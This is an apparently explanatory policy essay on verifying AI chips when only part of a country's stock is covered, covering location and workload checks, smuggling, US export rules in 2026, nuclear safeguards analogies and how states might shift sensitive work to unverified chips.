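# When only some of a country's AI chips are verified: sensitive work on domestic and smuggled chips

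## What it means when only some of a country's AI chips are verified

Verification of AI chips means that an outside party, such as a foreign government or an international inspectorate, can check where a country's AI chips are or what work they do. Its advocates want to use it to enforce export controls and to confirm that a state keeps to an agreement on military AI or on the training of very powerful models. The checks rely on features in the chip or on equipment attached to it, so they cover only chips whose makers and owners have accepted them. A country may well have other chips that it made itself, smuggled in, or bought before anyone asked for such features. The partial-coverage problem is that checks on some chips cannot by themselves show what a state does with the rest.

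In a hypothetical case, a state holds 100 AI chips of equal speed. It imported 40 with verification features, and the other 60 have none. An inspector watches the 40 for a year and finds them all doing commercial work such as chatbots, translation and advertising. This shows that the state ran no weapons project on those 40 chips that year. Any such project could have used at most the other 60.

The inspector still can't tell whether the state had a weapons project. The readings would be the same if it had none or if it ran its weapons work on the 60 unverified chips and its chatbots on the 40 verified ones, a practice known as segregation. The inspector may not know that there are 60 unverified chips, because the verification features on one chip can't be used to count the others. The problem can also arise without a plan to deceive. If the verified imported chips take over the chatbots,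 the unverified chips that used to run them become free for other work. Freeing unverified chips for sensitive work in this way is called displacement.

### Chips, operations and a common unit

An AI chip is a processor built to do very large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that US export controls target data-centre chips of this class rather than ordinary gaming cards. Developers use these chips for training, which creates or changes a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

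A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. A thousand H100s working at 40% of that peak for 90 days would complete about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Analysts instead convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100, measured by peak arithmetic speed. Coverage is verified compute divided by the state's total AI compute, both in H100e. Suppose the 40 verified imports in the invented case are H100s and the other 60 chips are domestic models half as fast. Those 60 chips equal 30 H100e, which brings the total to 70. Coverage is therefore 40/70, or 57%, compared with 40% by chip count. H100e is a crude unit that ignores memory and the links between chips, so it overstates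 how much real work a chip weak in those areas can do.

### What location checks and workload checks report

Location verification estimates where a chip is. In most proposals, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature that only its own secret key can produce, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds puts the chip no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. For a delay of 10 milliseconds that is 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. Using several landmarks narrows the area. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. According to AI Frontiers, artificially slow replies would also give a suspiciously wide range of possible positions. Key theft is a more serious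 weakness, because anyone who extracted the key could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's chips hold the key on the silicon itself, and extracting it would take highly specialised tools.

The method is cheap by the standards of the industry. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It also mentions a successful demonstration on H100s. The method deliberately gives only a rough location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that it "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". A rough location is enough for a customs investigator looking for diverted goods, but the inspector in the invented case would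 learn only that 40 chips are in the country that bought them.

Workload verification is a way to check what a chip has been doing. In its lighter forms, an inspector measures power draw, memory use and the traffic between chips. These measurements often distinguish training from inference, because a large training run needs constant communication among many chips, while inference can run on small groups. In a more demanding form, the owner declares each job and keeps records of it, such as snapshots of the model during training, and the inspector re-runs a small sample on a trusted machine to check that the results match. This is a much greater burden on the owner than answering a ping, since the records involve trade secrets and possibly state secrets. Workload verification also reveals little about purpose. A model that summarises documents does much the same arithmetic for a bank as for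 an army, so an inspector would need evidence about the customer as well as the chip even to conclude that the work was commercial.

### Where a state's computing power comes from

Verified imports are chips that a state buys openly and whose location or use an outsider can check. Only these chips count towards coverage. The state's other chips are unverified compute.

Some of the unverified chips are older legal imports. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips until the United States began restricting them in 2022, then bought weaker models that the rules still allowed. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Trump administration later relaxed controls on the H200, a stronger successor to the H100, and put a 25% tariff on it. Some of the older chips already contain the hardware that a location check needs, and a firmware update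 could in principle make them verifiable. The owner would have to cooperate, because an owner can decline the update or keep the chip off any network that a landmark can reach.

Domestic chips are harder to verify because foreign sellers don't control their design and export rules don't apply to them. They can be verified only if the state that makes them agrees.

Smuggled chips usually begin as legal exports to a country other than China. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully,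 I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The number of smuggled chips is much less certain, with estimates for 2024 alone ranging from tens of thousands to a million. A location feature can help when a chip is diverted, since investigators have a lead if a chip that should respond from Malaysia stops responding, but it will not show them what the chip is used for afterwards.

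Finally, a state's companies can rent chips abroad. The hardware stays in a data centre in, say, Malaysia or Singapore, and the customer sends in data and takes out a trained model over the internet. A location check on such a chip would find nothing wrong, because the chip is where its owner declared it to be. Coverage counts only the chips the state itself holds, so a claim about everything a country's developers have trained must account for rented chips separately. The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad, as reported in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Before new US rules intervened, the Institute for Progress had projected that this rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

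### US policy in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to make verification compulsory. It is meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern.

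That wording allows quite weak checks, such as pings from landmark servers or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, and that an owner with notice could move incriminating items before the auditors came. The objection is fair based on the quoted text, although Commerce would choose the mechanism and could choose a strict one, but none of the options covers the workloads that the chips run.

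Industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the remark is hearsay, but the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own products also suggest that tracking is feasible. The company announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. A year later it said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips ("neoclouds") must use the tool to verify the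 identity and location of Nvidia products for US government audits, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. That requirement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, now makes the narrower point that no company can stop smuggling alone.

The industry's worry about losing sales deserves more weight. Foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips may turn to suppliers such as Huawei, an argument Transformer lists against the bill. If that happened in a country under verification, each lost sale would shift computing power to chips that outsiders can't check, so a tracking mandate could lower the share of the country's computing power that is verified.

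By early December the bill was close to passing. In July Congress had moved to fold it and two other export-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered China's protest. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The final text was due within days. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment.

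The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has regulated rented chips since 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule took effect. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold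 is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters.

This rule should shrink the rented pool, but it adds no verification because it depends on what exporters know about their customers and sets no requirements for the chips themselves.

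### Whether anyone verifies chips in China now

No chip now in China is publicly known to be under mandated verification. The Chip Security Act has not taken effect, the November rule covers data centres outside China, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement is a condition the company itself sets for overseas cloud providers. Individual H200 licences might carry reporting duties that neither government has published, but few chips are arriving under them. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, while Beijing has withheld approval for a large consignment.

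China's coverage is therefore at or near zero, though it could still acquire a pool of verified imports. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips going to China needed no further restrictions. If such sales resumed after the Chip Security Act became law, the chips could arrive with location checks. An agreement between the two governments might add workload checks.

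How much those checks would prove depends on the size of the activity to be ruled out. Suppose an agreement forbids a training run that would occupy 80 of the invented state's 100 equal chips for a full year. If an inspector accounts for 40 chips all year, nobody can have completed that run within the year, because the other 60 would need 16 months. If the forbidden run needs only 20 chips, the same inspection would not rule it out, because the uninspected chips could complete it.

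## Stating the claim that verification is meant to support

How many chips need verifying depends on what the verification is supposed to prove. Exporters and treaty negotiators may have at least five different claims in mind:

1. This chip is where its owner declared it to be.
2. These chips did no forbidden training.
3. These chips serve no military user.
4. No threshold run has taken place anywhere in the country.
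5. The state's total compute stays under a cap.

A threshold run is the smallest training run, measured in FLOP, that an agreement either forbids or requires a state to declare. For simplicity, suppose the agreement forbids it, so that claim 4 rules out any run of that size or larger.

Claims 1 to 3 are about chips on a list. An inspector who has checked every chip on the list has checked everything these claims cover, however many other chips the country holds. Claims 4 and 5 are about the country's whole stock. To support them, the inspector must either check the whole stock or establish an upper limit on how large the unchecked part could be.

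### Claims about listed chips

The location claim requires the least verification. A seller who shipped 10,000 chips to Malaysia and wants to know whether they are still there needs a reply from each of them, regardless of any unverified clusters elsewhere. The Chip Security Act focuses on this claim, so it could work against smuggling even if nobody knew how many other chips China had.

The claim about forbidden training needs workload checks on every listed chip, or on a large enough random sample of them. An unverified cluster can make the claim harder to test, though it doesn't make it false. A state could split one forbidden run between verified and unverified chips, so that the verified chips' share looks like a small permitted job. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that small violations in two places can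 add up to a large one. They propose a buffer, such as halving the threshold that inspectors apply to each place. The claim worth testing is "these chips did no part of a forbidden run", which is stronger than "no forbidden run took place on these chips".

To show that chips serve no military user, an inspector needs to know who the customers are as well as what the chips do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats claims about intent as unverifiable even in theory, because they concern mental states rather than observable events. The claim therefore has to be about something an outsider can observe, such as a complete record of customer accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict military models by limiting data, for instance the use of weapons data, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow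 military applications. Random sampling is also most likely to miss small jobs.

If the army can use an unverified cluster instead, the claim that it does not use the verified chips remains true but loses most of its value. The claim may still satisfy a company that only wants to keep its own products out of an army's hands, but it should not reassure a defence ministry that worries about what the army can do.

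### Claims about the whole country

Suppose an inspector has checked all the verified chips and found no threshold run. To extend that finding to the whole country, the inspector must show that the unverified chips together could not have completed such a run in the period. This requires an upper bound on unverified compute, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the verification system.

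One unverified cluster is enough to defeat the claim, but only if it could have completed the run, alone or together with other unverified clusters. Whether small clusters should be counted together depends on how well developers can train a model across distant sites. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do this with minimal loss of efficiency. On that assumption, the inspector has to add up every unverified chip in the country.

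The amount of unverified compute therefore matters more than the percentage covered. A state with 1 million H100e and 90% coverage has 100,000 H100e unverified, while a state with 20,000 H100e and 50% coverage has only 10,000 and would find a large secret run much harder.

To verify a cap on total compute, an inspector must count every chip but needn't know what any of them is doing. The number of verified chips is only a minimum for the total. In the hypothetical state with 40 verified chips, an inspector can prove a breach of a 30-chip cap but can't prove compliance with a 60-chip cap. If the state is close to the cap, even a tiny unverified cluster could put it over.

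An inventory is the obvious tool for a cap. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes "hardware inventory reports", in which data-centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. Such a body would still depend on operators to list everything. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing the location of chips they regard as crucial to military power, so the chips of most concern may be the hardest to get onto the list.

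Both country-wide claims face what Harack and colleagues call an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has a data centre by showing it to the inspector, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others. Accounting for computing power helps somewhat because the total is finite, so the more a state shows is used for permitted work, the less is left for anything else. This works only if the total is right, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would make the result misleading. They add that money and skilled people committed to known production are not available for secret production, which allows a rough estimate of how large the error could be. That reasoning is less useful for smuggled chips, since a smuggler needs money but no chip factory.

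Until someone has a credible limit, the cautious course is to assume the worst about the unverified part. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed a similar rule for checking whether AI controls a drone's weapons. Inspectors would leave the secret parts of the drone's software closed and assume they contained AI until someone proved otherwise. Applied to a country, the rule would treat unverified compute as available for the forbidden activity. This is a planning assumption, not evidence that the state is cheating.

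### Declared uses, undeclared uses and hidden clusters

Baker and colleagues provide the most useful scheme for seeing which part of a claim a given check supports. They call the state that wants to show its compliance the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. The Prover declares its large AI clusters and what it used them for. "Large-scale" means, roughly, thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. The Verifier then has four tasks, which the paper labels as follows:

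- **1.A:** confirm that the declared work happened as declared.
- **1.B:** confirm that this work complied with the rules.
- **2.A:** confirm that the declared clusters did no large undeclared work.
- **2.B:** confirm that there are no large undeclared clusters that the state could use for violations.

If all four findings are true, the state has not used large-scale AI compute to break the rules. The narrower claim that listed chips did no forbidden training requires only 1.A, 1.B and 2.A. The claim that no threshold run took place anywhere in the country also requires 2.B.

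Features built into chips can help with the first three tasks. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, a chip starts up only with approved system software and holds a private key that its owner can't read. As it works, it signs certificates recording, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. The Verifier can compare these certificates with the declaration for 1.A and test the model for 1.B. The approved software may also be able to stop the owner from deleting certificates or failing to produce them. If so, undeclared work on a declared cluster would leave a record too, which covers 2.A.

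Nothing in this design helps find a hidden cluster. A chip without the feature signs no certificates, and the Verifier can't notice missing certificates unless it already knows the chip exists. Location checks help a little with 2.B, because they can show that the verified chips have not gone into a hidden cluster.

A manufacturer could make tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless the Verifier regularly renews a licence. These would be a partial exception, because a hidden cluster of them would be of little use for a violation. But Baker and colleagues say this gives assurance only after someone has tracked down the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably by less technical means. A state that makes its own chips could leave these restrictions out.

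The technology is not ready even for declared chips. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state, and that fixing this could mean replacing millions of chips. Devices attached to existing chips, such as monitors on network cables or power meters, may be easier to secure, but they too monitor only the clusters where they are installed.

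Comparing the four tasks also shows where to spend effort. A state that wants to hide a violation will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so the weakest task roughly determines the whole system's chance of detection. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations on declared clusters and 10% of those on hidden ones. A well-informed cheater who could use either would choose a hidden cluster and face a 10% risk of getting caught. Raising the 95% to 99% would strengthen the claim about the listed chips but not the country-wide claim.

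### Shavit's proposal to track chips from the factory

An early design for verifying training runs tried to prevent hidden clusters from forming. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that an international consortium monitor the factories that make advanced chips and follow each chip to its final owner. A directory would link every chip's identity number to that owner, and inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random. As of 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better, the range used for efficient AI training.

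Because of the directory, sampling a single chip from a forbidden run can expose the whole run. In Shavit's design, software on each chip records a fingerprint of the part of a model in the chip's memory, at random moments about once every ten days. The owner must then produce training records that explain each fingerprint.

Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100s and the threshold is about 10^25 FLOP. Its run goes on to twice that size, and the second half takes 30 days. Only fingerprints from the second half count, because the state could have stopped at the threshold. The second half would occupy at least 3,800 chips running at full speed, and about 95% of them would record a fingerprint in that time. A chip picked at random would then carry the evidence with a probability *q* of about 3.6%. After *s* inspections, the chance of having found at least one such chip is

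1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*,

which reaches 90% at about 63 inspections a month. Shavit's own table gives a total of 771 a year for this case.

The method works only if the directory is complete. If the same 3,800 chips are missing from it, *q* is zero, and inspectors could examine every listed chip each month without ever finding the run.

Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them. The paper says that these chips set a lower limit on the size of training run that the system can reliably detect, but Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips get faster. Shavit also recognized that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because chips used for scientific computing are hard to tell apart from chips used to train models. The guarantee would then cover only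 the chips that the Prover allowed the Verifier to monitor, and the Verifier would use its leverage to bring in more of them over time.

The assumption that someone can track every new chip from the factory was easier to defend when the concern was a company with imported chips. Shavit argued that other countries could detect new factories by watching sales of chipmaking equipment, but detecting a factory doesn't reveal how many chips it makes. If the state under verification has its own chip factories, the consortium needs that state's permission to monitor them. Smuggling adds a different problem, because a chip may be entered in the directory correctly and later disappear from its listed owner. Random inspections could reveal the loss, but not where the chip had gone.

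### Listed facilities and whole countries in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with the same distinction for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, has three kinds of safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2021). An item-specific agreement, based on INFCIRC/66, covers only the material and other items it names. A comprehensive agreement, based on INFCIRC/153, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Under a voluntary offer agreement, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states offers certain facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

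The agency words its conclusions to match. The table shows what the IAEA concluded for 2024.

| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with extra access under an Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| The same, but with the search for undeclared activity unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
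| Comprehensive, without an Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | 5, including China and the United States | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards by the agreed procedure |
| Item-specific | 3: India, Israel and Pakistan | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

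For another 15 states, the agency drew no conclusion, because older agreements for states with little nuclear material gave it too little information.

Safeguards specialists describe the difference between these rows in terms of correctness and completeness. A state's declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state should have declared. Inspectors concentrated mainly on correctness until the early 1990s, when it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite its comprehensive agreement, and events in North Korea raised similar concerns. According to the IAEA, these cases showed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material and activities. In 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader information and access to more places. Even so, by the end of 2024 the agency could draw the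 broadest conclusion for only 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force.

Correctness is close to 1.A in Baker and colleagues' scheme, while completeness corresponds to 2.A and 2.B. A deal that put verification features on China's imported chips would most resemble an item-specific agreement. Inspectors would know that other chips existed and that China was not obliged to show them. India is in a similar position with its reactors, because it separated the civil ones from the military ones under its nuclear deal with the United States. Checking China's imports could support only the kind of conclusion in the last row of the table, that the chips under verification stayed in permitted use.

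Inspectors can also lose the ability to verify that a declaration is correct, since they need access to the items it lists. In a statement to the agency's board, the EU noted that inspectors could not draw any conclusion in 2025 about material previously declared at several of Iran's nuclear facilities.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA measures its work against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025).

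Any "significant quantity" of chips, unlike one of nuclear material, has to come with a period of time. A state with half the chips needed for a quick training run can run them for twice as long, at least if their memory and connections are good enough for the model, whereas a state with half the material needed for a bomb can't make up the difference by waiting. A threshold for the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, can play part of the role that a significant quantity plays for nuclear material.

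The amount would also go out of date. The physics of plutonium doesn't change, but developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation, and each generation of chips is more powerful. Baker and colleagues conclude that it is probably not viable to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of compute or a fixed level of capability. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems and gain time for defences. For the same reason, Shavit expected that an agreement to control a fixed capability would require more inspections over time. An unverified remainder that was harmless when the parties signed could become large enough to matter even if the state acquired no more chips.

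Missing a violation also has different consequences for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb programme has to divert more material for each further bomb. Shavit notes that once a forbidden training run has produced a model, people can copy it undetectably and use it on much less specialised hardware. Inspectors who discover the run a year late may therefore have proof of a violation but no practical way to undo it.

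### What partial verification can still establish

Partial verification cannot support the claim that no threshold run took place in the country if the unverified chips could complete one, because the state can move the forbidden work to them. A similar problem arose in Iraq, where inspectors could find the state's declared material in order while a weapons programme continued elsewhere.

But many users of verification need to support only a narrower claim. A government that has licensed an export may need to know that the chips did not go on to a third country. Location checks on the exported chips can fully establish this, whatever other chips the buyer owns. Workload checks could also show that the exported chips were not used for forbidden training, which is a reasonable condition of sale.

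Partial checks also make cheating less convenient. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, thought verification effective if it detected militarily significant violations early enough for the other side to respond. Checks on only some of a country's chips usually fail that test for the country as a whole. Mittelsteadt argues that verification can still reduce harm if it leaves a potential cheater unsure about the chance of discovery. That effect is limited here, because a state that knows exactly which of its chips are verified has little to be unsure about and will avoid those chips unless it is short of others.

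The case for verifying some chips as practice is stronger. *Past, Current Status and the Future of Safeguards Implementation under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2* (Eltayb and Tsvetkov, 2023) notes that the IAEA's first inspection took place about ten years before the first comprehensive agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. Inspectors had therefore spent a decade checking listed items before any state accepted inspections of everything. Chip inspectors have even more to learn, because most of their tools have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to break the devices. Shavit suggests that companies start practising physical inspections in their data centres. A few thousand imported chips would be enough for much of this work.

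If a government allows a sale only because the chips will be verified, the sale may lead to displacement as well as the benefits. A seller who would otherwise have refused should then weigh the value of knowing where its chips are against how much the computing power freed by the sale would help the buyer's army or its most advanced laboratories.

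## Predicting which work will move to unverified chips

A state that holds both verified and unverified chips has to decide where to run each job. Using a verified chip may reveal something about the job to outsiders, while avoiding verification means using a slower domestic chip or a more expensive smuggled one. Because the state weighs these drawbacks against each other, an inspector can partly predict its choice.

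### The buyer's choice for each job

A state will tend to move a job to unverified chips when the expected damage from exposure exceeds the extra expense of the cheapest unverified chips that can do the work. The expected damage is the harm the state would suffer if outsiders learned about the job, multiplied by the chance that a check reveals it.

Smuggled chips have become expensive. By the end of October, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

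Suppose a job needs 100 such servers, and legal, verified ones cost 2 million yuan each, or 200 million in total. Suppose also that domestic chips could do the same work for 300 million, including the extra chips and electricity and the cost of rewriting the software. Smuggled servers would cost 600 million. The job then moves to domestic chips if the expected cost of exposure is above 100 million yuan. If the software can't run on domestic chips, the job moves to smuggled servers only if the expected cost of exposure is above 400 million.

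Small, secret jobs should move to unverified chips first, because the extra expense grows with the size of the job and the damage from exposure doesn't necessarily. A model that picks out ships in radar images may need only a few servers, and an army would pay a large premium to keep it secret. A shopping site's recommendation system may need thousands of servers and contain little that a foreign government wants.

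Which work a country moves to unverified chips also depends on what the inspector can check. A location check could give away the site of a weapons laboratory, but it wouldn't reveal a forbidden training run in an ordinary commercial data centre.

| Work | With location checks only | With workload checks as well |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and intelligence | Moves, because the site may be secret | Moves |
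| Training that an agreement forbids | May stay on verified chips | Moves, if the state has enough unverified chips |
| Permitted training of leading models | Stays on the best chips available | Mostly stays, unless the developer fears for its trade secrets |
| Commercial inference | Price and industrial policy decide | Price and industrial policy decide |

Stricter checks thus tell an inspector more about the verified chips, while giving the owner more reason to run sensitive work elsewhere.

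A company and its government may also disagree about which chips should run a job. The company pays for using a slower chip, but the state suffers most of the damage if a military secret leaks, so a contractor left to itself might run a sensitive government job on the cheapest hardware. A state worried about leaks will therefore make rules about which chips its agencies and contractors may use, and outsiders can sometimes learn of these rules.

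### Segregation by states that aren't cheating

States isolate classified computing whether or not they have signed an AI agreement. The US Defense Department keeps secret work on networks separate from the public internet, and US law has barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment since 2019. A Chinese weapons laboratory that refused an American chip with a location beacon would be taking a similar precaution.

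The seller may even require the buyer to keep military work off the imported chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the United States would consider licences for the H200 case by case, subject to security requirements. Three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Washington wanted Nvidia to vet its customers so that China's military could not access the chips. Nvidia had not accepted the terms as drafted. If a buyer kept to such terms, all its military work would run on other chips, so the absence of that work from the imported chips would not be evidence of cheating.

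### How verified imports free domestic chips

To see how large displacement can be, suppose a state has 800,000 H100e of domestic chips, all unverified. It uses 600,000 for commercial work and 200,000 for sensitive work. It then imports 500,000 H100e of verified chips and uses them only for commercial work.

If commercial users already had all the computing they wanted, most of their work would move to the imported chips. It would then run on the 500,000 verified H100e and 100,000 domestic ones, freeing 500,000 H100e of domestic chips and raising the capacity available for sensitive work from 200,000 to 700,000 H100e. Coverage would also rise, from zero to 38% (500,000 out of 1.3 million), so a government that judged the deal by coverage alone would see an improvement even though the capacity for sensitive work had more than tripled.

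The number is smaller if commercial users were short of chips before the sale, because some of the imports go to work that nobody was doing. With *I* for verified imports and *U* for unmet commercial demand, the domestic capacity freed is

*I* − *U*,

though it can't fall below zero or exceed the 600,000 H100e that were doing commercial work. The table gives three cases.

| Total commercial demand (H100e) | Unmet before the imports | Domestic chips freed | Domestic chips available for sensitive work |
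|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| 900,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,100,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

The lower rows apply if the government lets commercial users fill their unmet demand first. It could instead hold commercial work at its old level and take all 500,000 H100e for the army, without leaving companies worse off than before the sale. Unmet demand therefore makes large displacement less likely, but not impossible.

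Displacement also doesn't increase the maximum compute the state could use in an emergency. The state had 800,000 H100e of unverified compute before the sale and has the same amount afterwards, so an inspector who cautiously assumes that all of it is available for forbidden work would use the same figure both times. But before the sale, the state could have seized the 600,000 commercial H100e only by shutting down chatbots, payment systems and factory software, whereas afterwards it can take most of them without shutting anything down.

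Over several years, imports might also shrink the pool of unverified chips by taking customers from domestic makers such as Huawei. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's survey of Chinese writing on Nvidia's H200 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that one of the main objections to buying the chip is that it would take sales and experience away from domestic makers. But imports can reduce the number of domestic chips only while domestic makers have trouble selling them. If they can sell every chip they produce, imported chips add to the country's total without replacing domestic ones.

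### Chinese rules that sort work by sensitivity

China has no verified chips, so nobody can yet observe how it would divide work between verified and unverified ones. But it has made rules about foreign chips in general, and some of them depend on how sensitive the work is.

The clearest sign that Beijing sees exposure as harmful came in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Xinhua noted that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking and positioning functions. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Nvidia denied this, saying on its blog that its chips contained no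 back doors, kill switches or spyware.

No public evidence has supported the accusation, which may also have served as a bargaining move or a favour to Chinese chipmakers. But the buyer's suspicion is a better guide to where work will go than whether that suspicion is justified. A ministry that fears a hidden switch will count that risk against using the chip, even if the only feature on it is a location check. The Cyberspace Administration later raised the same objection to a real verification feature. It questioned whether Nvidia's optional software for confirming a chip's approximate location amounted to a back door, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia presented the software as a tool for managing data centres and said that it could not control chips remotely.

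Guidance to Chinese buyers followed within weeks. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20. The notices were strongest about government and national-security work, whether done by state enterprises or private companies. They therefore separated work by sensitivity and covered private contractors, who would otherwise have little reason to pay for a safer chip.

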